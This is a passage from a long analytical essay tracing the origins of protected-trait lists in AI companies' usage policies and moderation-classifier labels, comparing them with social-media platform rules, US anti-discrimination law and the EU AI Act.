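If that is right, the 2023 rule covered the same conduct. Its wording may have been different, since a drafter can simplify a rule by deleting a list and relying on the general term. It is therefore unclear whether Google ever named traits in this policy. There is also no record of anyone joining Google from a rival platform to write its AI rules, so the rewrite can't be matched to such a hire.

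Google and OpenAI publish short rules, but they may still have lists in their confidential enforcement guidelines. Developers also need definitions when they train their models. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say they train models on human feedback to make them less likely to produce output that would break their usage policies. Meta, for example, named discrimination among the harms that this training was meant to reduce in Llama 2, and the acceptable use policy in the model's licence also covers discrimination.

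The people who judge a model's answers for this purpose would presumably receive more guidance than the words "hate speech". A list from Facebook could have reached OpenAI or Google in that guidance and never appeared on a public page. Anthropic could also have named caste in its internal guidance long before November 2026, and a reader relying on the publication date would then look for the wrong new hire.

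### Setting the changes beside the arrivals

Rao started as Anthropic's head of trust and safety in September 2023, the month the six-trait list took effect. He almost certainly arrived too late to have brought the list from YouTube or Airbnb. The terms of 6 September already referred to an Acceptable Use Policy, and the version with the six traits followed nine days later.

Anthropic's later practice makes it even less likely that he wrote the list. The company announced the September 2025 revision a month before it took effect, and the November 2026 revision five weeks before. If it gave similar notice in 2023, the list was public by the middle of August, before he joined. The publication date is therefore the relevant one for ruling out a newcomer, and it can be a month or more earlier than the effective date printed at the top of a policy.

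This table gives the most plausible explanation of each change.

| Change | When it became public | Known recent arrivals | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first six traits | By September 2023 | Rao, that month | Unknown; Rao is unlikely to be the source |
| "National origin" for "nationality" | Probably August 2025 | Possibly Orr, from an AI laboratory | Legal source |
| Caste and disability added, closing phrase dropped | October 2026 | No dated arrival from a platform | Deliberate drafting; the source of "caste" is unknown |
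| OpenAI's "Content guidelines" | November 2021 | One employee; possibly Willner | Unknown without the wording |
| OpenAI's "hate-based violence" | October 2025 | No dated arrival from a platform | Deliberate drafting, in a general style |

None of these changes clearly fits the explanation that staff brought wording from social-media platforms. The strongest remaining candidate is Anthropic's original list, because an unnamed drafter with platform experience could have written it in 2023. But the same drafter could equally have copied another developer's page or written down six familiar traits, and the dates don't make any of these explanations more likely than the others.

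Even if staff arrivals and wording changes matched more closely, the timing would be weak evidence that new staff were responsible. La Opinión reports that Anthropic reviews its rules every year, and its last two revisions took effect 14 months apart. If one specialist had joined in October 2025 and another in July 2026, and either could have proposed the word "caste", it would have appeared in the same revision whichever of them proposed it.

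Buckley, who leads child safety policy at OpenAI, and Fishman, who works on violence there, had both joined by July, before the company's November 2026 revision. In that revision, OpenAI clarified its protections for children and teenagers. It lists this among four changes, none of which concerns hate. In Fishman's area, the phrase "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" did not change.

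OpenAI might have revised its child safety text without Buckley, because it was already working on child safety and had introduced parental controls before he joined. Fishman may have rewritten the internal guidance on hate-based violence without changing the public phrase. No public biography identifies anyone who worked on Anthropic's rule on discrimination, so we can't use biographies to link its wording on caste to a particular person.

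## Comparisons between companies: which list terms AI developers share with platforms and with statutes

Seven of the eight traits in Anthropic's list also appear in Meta's rule on hateful conduct, with small differences in wording such as "religious affiliation" for "religion". The eighth, gender, corresponds to Meta's "sex" and "gender identity". American discrimination law contains most of the same traits, so Anthropic did not necessarily borrow them from a platform.

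Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 added disability, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay counts as sex discrimination under Title VII. Six of Anthropic's eight traits could have come from these rules alone, if "gender" is counted as "sex". The other two are ethnicity and caste.

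OpenAI and Google publish no list of traits to compare. OpenAI's February 2023 policy survives mainly as short headings, which don't show whether the full rule on hate included such a list. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), a study of how ChatGPT's refusals vary with what users reveal about themselves, quotes the fuller text from a copy archived on 10 January 2024. That text prohibited content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on identity" and named no traits. OpenAI's changelog records no revision between February 2023 and that day, so OpenAI probably adopted this wording, without Facebook's list, while Willner ran its trust and safety team.

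In 2024, the hate speech policy of Google's subsidiary YouTube listed many protected groups. Google's AI policy staff work in the same trust and safety department and could easily have copied that list, but the current AI policy has only the words "hate speech". Evidently, a company that owns a platform does not automatically use the platform's list in its AI policy.

### Terms that separate the possible sources

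Race and religion appear in both platforms' and statutes' lists, but a few rarer terms can distinguish the two. The table shows where six of the rarer terms appear. Most of the dates for Meta come from *Scope Creep* (2023), in which the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech studied how eight social-media platforms changed their hate speech rules.

| Term | Meta | YouTube in 2024 | Anthropic | US federal law |
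|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | Named by 2018 | Named | Added in the November 2026 revision | No statute names it |
| Serious disease | "Disease" named by 2011 | Absent | Absent | Often counts as a disability |
| Veteran status | Absent | Named | Absent | Protected in employment |
| Immigration status | Partial protection, public by 2018 | Named | Absent | Citizenship status protected in hiring |
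| National origin | Named by 2011 | Absent | Probably added in September 2025 | Named since 1964 |
| Nationality | In a 2019 rule on hate organisations | Named | Named from 2023, later replaced | Not in Title VII |

"Caste" is the most useful of these words for tracing where the wording came from. YouTube announced in June 2019 that it would ban videos claiming one group was superior on grounds that included caste, and X's rule also named it by 2023. A few laws name it too, including India's constitution, which has forbidden the state to discriminate by caste since 1950, and Seattle's anti-discrimination law, which added it in 2023. US federal anti-discrimination statutes don't list caste, so a lawyer could have proposed the word to Anthropic but would have had to find it elsewhere.

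A platform is therefore the likelier source of "caste", though probably not by a wide margin. It is much harder to tell whether a former platform employee brought the word to Anthropic, because it had been on platforms' public pages for about eight years when Anthropic adopted it, and any drafter could have found it there. A former moderator would also know more specific rules, such as Meta's removal of posts that refer to Dalits, people at the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy, as menial labourers. An equally specific example in Anthropic's rule would be better evidence of platform experience, but the published rule gives no examples.

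Facebook's list has long included "serious disease". The earliest Community Standards that The Future of Free Speech could trace, from 2011, named disease alongside disability, and the moderators' manual that leaked in 2012 had "serious disease". A lawyer would have little reason to list disease separately, because American disability law already covers many serious illnesses. No known version of Anthropic's list includes disease.

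The more telling omission from Anthropic's list of September 2023 is disability, which Facebook had named publicly since 2011. If Anthropic's drafters had started from Facebook's list as it then stood, they would have had to drop disability, serious disease and caste. They might have cut serious disease, an unusual entry, to shorten the list, but that is a poor explanation for cutting disability, one of the most familiar traits in discrimination law. A drafter might have forgotten disability when writing from memory, or relied on the closing phrase "any other identifying trait" to cover it. Even so, Anthropic is unlikely to have copied Facebook's list directly in 2023.

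The omission of disability is also evidence against a statute as the source of the first list. A lawyer working from American employment law would almost certainly have included disability and written "national origin" rather than "nationality". The original six traits look most like familiar ones chosen informally by someone who expected the closing phrase to cover the rest.

Anthropic's rule does not mention veteran status, which YouTube's list includes. American companies also routinely mention veterans in their equal-opportunity notices, and a 1994 federal law forbids employers to discriminate against people for their military service. Because the rule omits the term, there is no sign that someone copied its wording from YouTube's list or a hiring notice.

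Facebook added immigration status to its rules because of the events in Europe described earlier. In September 2020 the company replaced the term in its main rule with "refugees, migrants, immigrants, and asylum seekers", according to The Future of Free Speech. Meta's rule for advertisers, *Inflammatory content*, still lists immigration status alongside race, caste and serious disease. If an AI policy gave migrants partial protection, or listed the main rule's four groups in the same order, it would be hard to explain without Meta's text, but Anthropic's policy does neither.

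These absences are weaker evidence than a shared unusual term would be, because Anthropic names only eight traits, and a drafter who wanted a short list had to leave some out.

### What "national origin" and "nationality" can show

Anthropic's switch from "nationality" to "national origin" looked like a lawyer's correction, partly because the same section gained another American legal term. Facebook used both terms, so its history is little evidence for or against that explanation.

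Facebook's rule on hate listed "national origin" from 2011. But by 2019 its separate rule on dangerous organisations defined a hate organisation as one that attacks people for traits including "race, religious affiliation, nationality, ethnicity, gender". A former Facebook employee who had worked mainly with the second rule might naturally write "nationality", and so might a former YouTube employee. The use of "nationality" in Anthropic's 2023 list therefore doesn't rule out a drafter from either company, although it makes Facebook's main hate rule a less likely model.

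Facebook may have changed its internal instructions two or three years before its public page, so the public dates may not show when it adopted a term. The Future of Free Speech finds gender identity in the public list from 2015, but the leaked manual shows that moderators were already using it by 2012. ProPublica reported in 2017 that Facebook had added age, but the public list did not include it until March 2020, and then only in combination with another protected trait.

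This delay could help identify terms that staff brought with them. If an AI developer had published a term while it was still only in a platform's internal rules, a former employee would be a much more likely source than the platform's public page. All eight terms in Anthropic's list were on public pages long before Anthropic used them, so none passes this test.

Policies that list identical terms can also have different rules. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rule to allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation (Fortune, 2025). The list of traits did not change, so a comparison of lists would not show that the rule now gave less protection for gender and sexual orientation.

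### Whether short lists match by chance

The match between Anthropic's and Meta's lists may mean nothing, because any two short lists of familiar traits could look alike. Comparing the order of the traits is one way to test this.

Anthropic's original list named six traits in this order: race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, and sexual orientation. Six traits make 15 pairs, and two lists agree on a pair if they put the same trait first. For example, Anthropic's list and Meta's both put race before religion. The comparison below treats "national origin" as "nationality" and "sex" as "gender".

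| List compared with Anthropic's original six | Traits in common | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's current rule on hateful conduct | 6 | 13 of 15 |
| Meta's rule for advertisers | 6 | 13 of 15 |
| Facebook's 2019 definition of a hate organisation | 6 | 13 of 15 |
| Title VII | 4 | 5 of 6 |

If drafters ordered traits at random, two lists would agree on the order of half the pairs on average. Six traits have 720 possible orders, and only 20 of them agree with a given list on at least 13 of the 15 pairs, so the chance of so close a match would be about 2.8%. Three such matches seem to be strong evidence that Anthropic copied Meta.

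Meta's 2019 definition and its current hate rule agree on the order of only 11 of 15 pairs of terms. Anthropic's list is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so its similarity to Meta's lists does not show that it was copied from them. Anthropic's list also agrees with Title VII on five of six pairs, and Congress passed that law 40 years before Facebook existed. The similarities probably come from habits that drafters share, such as starting with race and putting sexual orientation near the end.

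The two traits Anthropic added in 2026 don't follow Meta's order, because Meta puts disability before caste.

The choice of traits raises the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every drafter has a 90% chance of including each of six familiar traits and decides on each one separately. One drafter would include all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and two drafters who never saw each other's work would both do so about 28% of the time. But if each had only a 5% chance of including serious disease, both would include it in 1 case out of 400.

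The sceptic is therefore right that the presence and order of Anthropic's original six traits in Meta's rule provide almost no evidence of borrowing. The objection is weaker for caste, and it fails completely for another list in the same policy.

### A list whose source can be identified

Anthropic's ban on biometric sorting, introduced in June 2024, likely comes from Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act. OpenAI had a shorter version of the ban. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers test AI models for harmful answers, quotes it from an earlier edition of OpenAI's policy.

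| Wording | EU AI Act | Anthropic, 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI, before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "deduce or infer" | "infer" | "deduce or infer" |
| Race | First | First | First |
| Political opinions | Second | Second | Second |
| Trade union membership | Third | Third | Absent |
| Beliefs | "religious or philosophical" | "religious or philosophical" | "religious" |
| Sex life | Fifth | Fifth | Absent |
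| Sexual orientation | Last | Last | Last |

Anthropic's list has every item in the same order as the Act, with trade union membership third. This order shows that the drafters used the Act rather than the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The Regulation has a similar list of sensitive data but puts trade union membership after religious and philosophical beliefs.

The AI Act probably includes union membership because of privacy law. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act rests partly on the EU's power to legislate on data protection, which covers the Act's ban on biometric categorisation by law enforcement. The Act lists facts about people that could be dangerous to reveal. Its list therefore differs from the list in a rule on hate, which covers groups that others attack, though both include race.

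OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have consulted the Act separately. Anthropic's policy lists trade union membership, philosophical beliefs and sex life, which it couldn't have taken from OpenAI's shorter list. OpenAI's policy includes the words "deduce or", which are in the Act but not in Anthropic's policy.

The timing also fits, since Anthropic's wording took effect on 6 June 2024. According to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force that August and its bans began to apply in February 2025. Someone at Anthropic was therefore working from the legislation eight months before the ban applied. OpenAI revised its policy to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, just before the deadline, and its shorter list most likely appeared then.

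NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Policy* attributes that list to OpenAI's October 2025 update. This must be a mistake, because a printout of the October text on Databricks' site doesn't contain it. The article is still useful because it reproduces the surrounding rules. They include a counterpart to each of the eight prohibitions in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, from social scoring to facial recognition databases, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence.

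OpenAI's staff clearly knew the full list, because the compliance page includes trade union membership and sex life, as does a second help page where OpenAI advises customers on the Act. The drafters of the usage policy shortened the list and introduced it with "such as", which turned the items into examples. In October 2025 they removed the examples, leaving only a general ban on "inferring sensitive attributes" in the current policy.

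In two steps, OpenAI removed nearly all the wording that showed where this rule came from. A reader with only the current text could not reconstruct the European list from those three words. The remaining clue is that the neighbouring bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction also resemble the Act. Other short rules may have lost evidence of their sources in the same way. OpenAI's phrase "hate-based violence" contains no platform wording, but its drafters may still have consulted a platform's list.

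Anthropic's 2024 rule on exploitation used the exact words of the EU AI Act, "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Anthropic later changed "due to" to "based on" and added examples such as predatory lending. It also added an exception "for medical or safety reasons" to its ban on systems that infer emotions. The Act allows the same exception for workplaces and schools, so someone evidently went back to the statute after the first draft.

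The biometric list in Anthropic's policy came from a European statute, while the discrimination list probably began as an informal selection, so a finding about where one list came from can't be extended to the whole document. The biometric list also shows that a lawyer or legally trained specialist can put wording into a usage policy without help from a former moderator.

### What systematic comparisons have counted

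Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, the largest comparison of AI usage policies cited here, examines the rules of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Klyman read every line of the policies, listed the 127 uses they prohibited, and then recorded which of those uses each policy covered. He counted a use as covered only if the policy's language was nearly identical to the wording on his list.

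Discrimination was among the most common prohibitions by 2024, appearing in 21 of the 30 policies, while harassment or abuse appeared in 26. The presence of a discrimination rule in a new policy therefore needs no special explanation. Klyman also found that more than 40 of the 127 categories concerned content that could be illegal, including discrimination against a protected class, and he reads this as developers trying to reduce their liability. This is some evidence that lawyers were a source of the rules, though not that they were the source of any particular list.

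Klyman then measured how similar the policies were. For each pair of developers, he calculated the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, either because both prohibited the use or because neither did. Anthropic's agreement was below 0.6 with each of six developers, including Amazon, Cohere and Meta. (The Meta document was the licence for its Llama 2 model, not Facebook's hate speech rule.)

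This measure can't detect copying, because it counts shared silence as agreement. Together, an AI company, prohibited seven uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi prohibited six. Even if none of these overlapped, the two policies would differ on only 13 categories:

(127 − 13) / 127 ≈ 0.90

Two developers could thus reach 90% agreement with no prohibitions in common. Long policies can score lower even when they share many prohibitions. Anthropic prohibited 69 uses and OpenAI 46, so they had to differ on at least 23 categories. Their agreement couldn't exceed about 82%, even if OpenAI had taken all its rules from Anthropic.

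Klyman identifies a source for shared wording in one case. Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, prohibited content that subverts state power, overthrows the socialist system or undermines national unity, and he traces this wording to China's official safety requirements for generative AI. The two policies were also among the most similar in his sample. As with the biometric lists, a common legal source explains the match, so there is no need to assume that either company hired the other's staff.

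*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal study, compares the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google by topic. Under sexual content, Anthropic and Google both prohibit generating "sexually explicit content", OpenAI also prohibits "suggestive" content, and Meta lists only "sexual solicitation". Grouping policies by topic helps readers find what developers forbid, but it makes the policies look more alike than their wording is.

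The Future of Free Speech compares successive versions of each platform's rules, so it comes closer to the history of the lists. Facebook's 2005 terms prohibited "racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable" content. By 2009 Facebook had cut this to "content that is hateful", with no traits, but by 2011 its Community Standards named nine. A platform can therefore drop a list and later bring one back in another document, much as OpenAI has alternated between general phrases and specific items in its rules. The study concludes that Facebook's added detail mostly widened the rule's coverage. It found no clear reason why age and occupation count only in combination with another trait.

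None of the three studies measured how much text one company had reused from another or traced a list to the person who drafted it. Klyman's table could not have shown either, because a policy scores the same 1 for discrimination whether its list says "nationality" or "national origin", and whether or not it mentions caste.

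## Classifier labels, licences and shared taxonomies: wording that moves without staff

OpenAI publishes a list of protected traits in the documentation for a classifier, not in its usage policy. The classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and developers can use it for free to check what people type into their products and what a model answers. The documentation defines hate by eight traits of the people it targets: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste.

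OpenAI had published this list by August 2022, more than four years before Anthropic added "caste" to its own. If "nationality" counts as "national origin", the eight traits on OpenAI's list match the eight in Anthropic's latest policy. Anthropic's drafters could therefore have found them all in a competitor's documentation, without hiring anyone from a social-media platform.

### From a definition to a classifier

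*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier, starting with a taxonomy, or set of defined categories, that covered sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The paper defines hateful content as abuse of groups or their members "because of their group identities", without naming any traits. The category includes threats, derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements, but excludes neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them.

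The eight traits appear in a shorter definition that accompanied the team's test data, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022). OpenAI last changed those files on 9 August 2022, the day before it launched the tool.

The team then turned its definitions into instructions for the annotators who label examples. Vague instructions forced annotators to rely on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels hampered the classifier's training. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and on examples where outside annotators disagreed with its own auditors, then added clearer definitions and more examples. Facebook had the same problem when its reviewers had to decide what was racist, and solved it in much the same way.

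The annotators also needed hateful examples to label, but only 0.17% of the samples that the team picked at random from customers' traffic were hateful. When the team used an earlier version of the classifier to pick likely or doubtful cases, the share rose to 3.09%. To get started, the team used about half of a public data set of comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that works on online abuse. Jigsaw's annotators had judged those comments by Jigsaw's categories, so some of their judgements entered OpenAI's classifier too.

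Finally, the team trained the classifier on the labelled examples to score each text for each category. Because the classifier learns from the examples rather than the written list, a trait can be on the list but have little effect on the scores. Much of the data came from an American context, and only about 5% of the training samples were not in English. The samples may have included very few attacks on people for their caste, and Markov and colleagues report no separate results for any trait.

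The data can also cover groups that the list leaves out. Immigration status is not among the eight traits, but the team's training data included 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants", taken from an academic test of hate speech detectors. The academics had marked 17 of them as hateful, so the classifier could treat the bare phrase as hate. Someone comparing only the written lists would miss this influence.

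### The label and the written policy

The classifier's definition shares the phrase "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on" with OpenAI's usage policy of January 2024. The definition then names the eight traits, where the policy had only "identity". Two drafters are very unlikely to choose the same three verbs in the same order independently, so one text probably came from the other, or both came from an older one.

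It is harder to tell whether the policy wording or the classifier label came first. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes hateful content as something the company's content policy already prohibited. This suggests that the classifier's categories followed the policy. Someone may have replaced "identity" with eight traits because annotators needed to know which identities counted. But the announcement doesn't quote the policy, so a drafter could have written the label first and shortened it for the policy later.

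The two texts have since diverged. OpenAI cut the policy's wording to "hate-based violence" in October 2025 but kept the label. In June 2026 it repeated the eight traits in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), under the heading "Policy and taxonomy definitions". By then it had replaced the classifier with one built on the newer GPT-4o, as it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*.

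OpenAI revised other definitions during those years but kept the wording and order of the eight traits. In 2022 it defined harassment as content that might "torment or annoy individuals". The current definition is content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language", which reuses the verbs from the definition of hate.

A later addition helps to explain why the label lists protected groups when the policy does not. Hateful content about "non-protected groups (for example, chess players)" now counts as harassment, so anyone choosing between the hate and harassment categories has to know which groups are protected. A usage policy that forbids both doesn't need that distinction. The label's list is also closed, with no "such as" or catch-all phrase, which makes it more like the list Facebook gave its reviewers than like Anthropic's.

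### Who wrote OpenAI's label

The 2022 paper's eight authors all worked at OpenAI. The paper does not list their earlier employers, and no career record cited here connects any of them with a platform's policy team. One of the eight is Todor Markov, the researcher who appeared on a podcast with Dave Willner.

Willner had been head of trust and safety for about six months when the list came out. He is neither an author nor one of the colleagues thanked for feedback. His team could still have supplied the definition, since the researchers needed categories that matched the company's policy. But the list differs from the one he knew at Facebook. It has "nationality" instead of "national origin", leaves out serious disease, and includes caste, which Facebook probably added after he left.

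Markov and colleagues cite no platform rule or statute as the source of their definition of hate. They mention YouTube and Reddit only as examples of companies with large moderation systems, and they cite academic research for the usual meaning of hate speech. They do note, in the section on sexual content, that one subcategory "mapped most closely to what's illegal in USA". Since they disclosed a legal basis there, the fact that they mention none for hate is weak evidence that no statute was involved.

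### How Google's descriptions moved between categories

Google's labels show copying more clearly, because someone apparently made a mistake in the process. The oldest relevant label belongs to Perspective API, a Jigsaw tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The tool scores "identity attack" separately, and *HateBench* (2025), a study of hate speech detectors, quotes that label's definition.

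Google used a similar sentence in an early version of *Safety settings*, its guide to the filters for PaLM, the model family that preceded Gemini. For the Gemini filters, Google put the same sentence under a different heading, "Harassment", in July 2024, and it was still there in November 2025. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, has it under "Hate Speech".

| Document | Category | Description |
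|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Identity attack | "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" |
| PaLM settings | Derogatory | "Negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes" |
| Gemini settings, 2024 and 2025 | Harassment | Same sentence as for PaLM |
| Gemini settings, 2024 and 2025 | Hate speech | "Content that is rude, disrespectful, or profane" |
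| Google Cloud guide | Hate speech | Same sentence as for PaLM |

The PaLM sentence is so close to Perspective's that whoever drafted it probably adapted Perspective's wording. In the Gemini settings, the description of hate speech looks more like Perspective's definition of toxicity, and read literally, it would count a swear word as hate speech. Most likely, someone renamed the categories and matched two of them with the wrong descriptions. The mismatch lasted at least 16 months, much as meaningless variations lasted in bond contracts. If another company's settings contained the same mismatch, it would be good evidence of copying.

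Google has since rewritten the description for Gemini. The current *Safety settings* refer to violence or hatred against people "based on certain attributes", without naming any. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for Google's app-development platform Firebase, has a fuller version that gives race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation and gender identity as examples of protected attributes.

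So Google also has a list of traits for its AI products, although its Prohibited Use Policy has none. "Veteran status" is the most informative item because it also appears in YouTube's hate speech policy. American employment law protects veterans too, but it is a less obvious model for a hate speech filter. If the drafter did start from YouTube's list, someone dropped caste and immigration status, either in this list or in an earlier Google policy. The wording could have moved within Google without anyone changing employer.

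### Labels that travel with software

Developers outside Google and OpenAI adopt these labels when they use the tools. garak, a program that tests AI models for weaknesses, includes Perspective's definition of identity attack word for word in its code. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a component that sends text to OpenAI's classifier and returns scores in its 13 categories. A developer who installs it gets OpenAI's definition of hate without writing one or reading OpenAI's usage policy.

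Wording can also outlast the product it described. Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the definition will stay in garak's code until someone removes it.

Researchers blur the labels' differences further by treating them as interchangeable. *HateBench* uses OpenAI's "hate" score and Perspective's "identity attack" score as two measures of hate speech, although OpenAI's definition lists eight traits and Perspective's lists none. Markov and colleagues matched the same two categories when they compared their classifier with Perspective.

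People who reuse a label sometimes write a new list of the identities it covers. Jigsaw released a large set of comments labelled for toxicity and identity (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*). The identity labels cover gender, sexuality, religion, race and disability, according to a research script by the Community Data Science Collective. Someone later turned such comments into exercises for language models, now in Hugging Face's *task325 jigsaw classification identity attack*. The instructions define an identity attack as rudeness about someone's identity, "including appearance, race, gender, and sexual orientation".

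That list leaves out religion, but the first example of an identity attack in the same instructions is a comment about "crazy muslims". A model trained on these exercises would learn from the examples to protect religion anyway. The new list looks like a quick summary written without a platform's rulebook or a statute at hand.

Industry benchmarks could spread wording in the same way. The consortium MLCommons, for example, runs AILuminate, which tests models for harmful answers by category. A developer that wants a good result has a reason to adopt the benchmark's categories, regardless of who works on its policy team.

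### Licences that carry a whole policy

A licence can pass on an entire usage policy unchanged. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, use the licence that Meta wrote for Llama 2, according to an earlier study cited in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Anyone who releases a model under that licence also adopts Meta's acceptable use policy, without having to hire anyone from Meta.

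The figure counts models, not developers, and one developer can publish many versions of a model. More importantly, the 3,000 models share one text, which was drafted at Meta. A survey that counted each model's policy separately would find strong agreement among AI developers only because of that shared text.

Meta's staff presumably had Facebook's rules available when they wrote the Llama 2 policy. If they used those rules, wording from a social-media platform reached thousands of AI models without its drafters changing jobs, so career records would not show it.

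OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write their own usage policies, so licences do not explain the wording. Licences matter more for small developers, few of which can afford a policy team. Even these developers' rules may change in private, because developers often make custom contracts with the cloud companies that distribute their models. It is unclear how far these contracts alter the public rules.

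### How much this leaves for staff moves to explain

Anthropic's list of traits could plausibly have come from OpenAI's label rather than from a former platform employee. The table compares the lists, treating "ethnic origin" as ethnicity and "gender identity" as gender.

| Trait | OpenAI's label, since 2022 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Google's Firebase guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
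| Race, ethnicity, religion | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Gender, sexual orientation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Nationality or national origin | "Nationality" | "Nationality" | "National origin" | "Nationality" |
| Disability | Named | Absent | Named | Named |
| Caste | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Age | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Veteran status | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |

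OpenAI's list ends with disability and caste. A drafter who cut those two items and added "or any other identifying trait" would have had Anthropic's six traits of 2023, with only "gender" in a different place. This would also explain why Anthropic's list omits disability.

Borrowing from OpenAI's label is still only a possibility. The six traits are so familiar that a drafter could have written them from memory, and the rest of Anthropic's sentence has little in common with OpenAI's. The order of the traits isn't evidence of borrowing either, since Anthropic's order matches OpenAI's label on 12 of the 15 pairs of traits and Meta's rule on hateful conduct on 13.

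The match in 2026 is more striking because it includes caste and leaves out age. An American lawyer filling gaps in the old list would probably have thought of age before caste. Someone who checked the list against OpenAI's label would have added exactly the two traits that Anthropic added. Meta's rule fits slightly less well, because someone working from it would also have had to leave out serious disease. Anthropic did not need a former moderator to supply the word "caste", since it could have taken it from either company's public page, though it may have used neither.

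The objection to this argument is that people from platforms may have written the labels. If a former platform employee wrote OpenAI's definition in 2022 and Anthropic later copied it, the wording still came with platform staff, but to OpenAI rather than Anthropic. The same applies to Google, where people from the department that handles YouTube's rules may have written the Gemini list, and to Jigsaw, whose staff built Perspective for moderating comments.

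This objection is a good one about where the wording came from. It gives much less support to the idea that hiring explains why so many AI policies look alike, because one person can write a label that hundreds of strangers then reuse. Treating every resulting list as evidence of staff movement would count the same person repeatedly.

It is therefore more plausible that staff brought platform wording to OpenAI's label than to any later list. In August 2022, its drafters had no earlier AI developer's list to copy, at least among those cited here. Willner was in charge of trust and safety, and closed lists of protected groups are typical of platforms. However, platforms' lists had been public for years, and none of the known contributors has a documented platform background. The labelling instructions would be a better place to look for traces of a platform's rulebook than the published definition,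 because they contain the detailed examples and borderline cases. Markov and colleagues describe these instructions but do not reproduce them.
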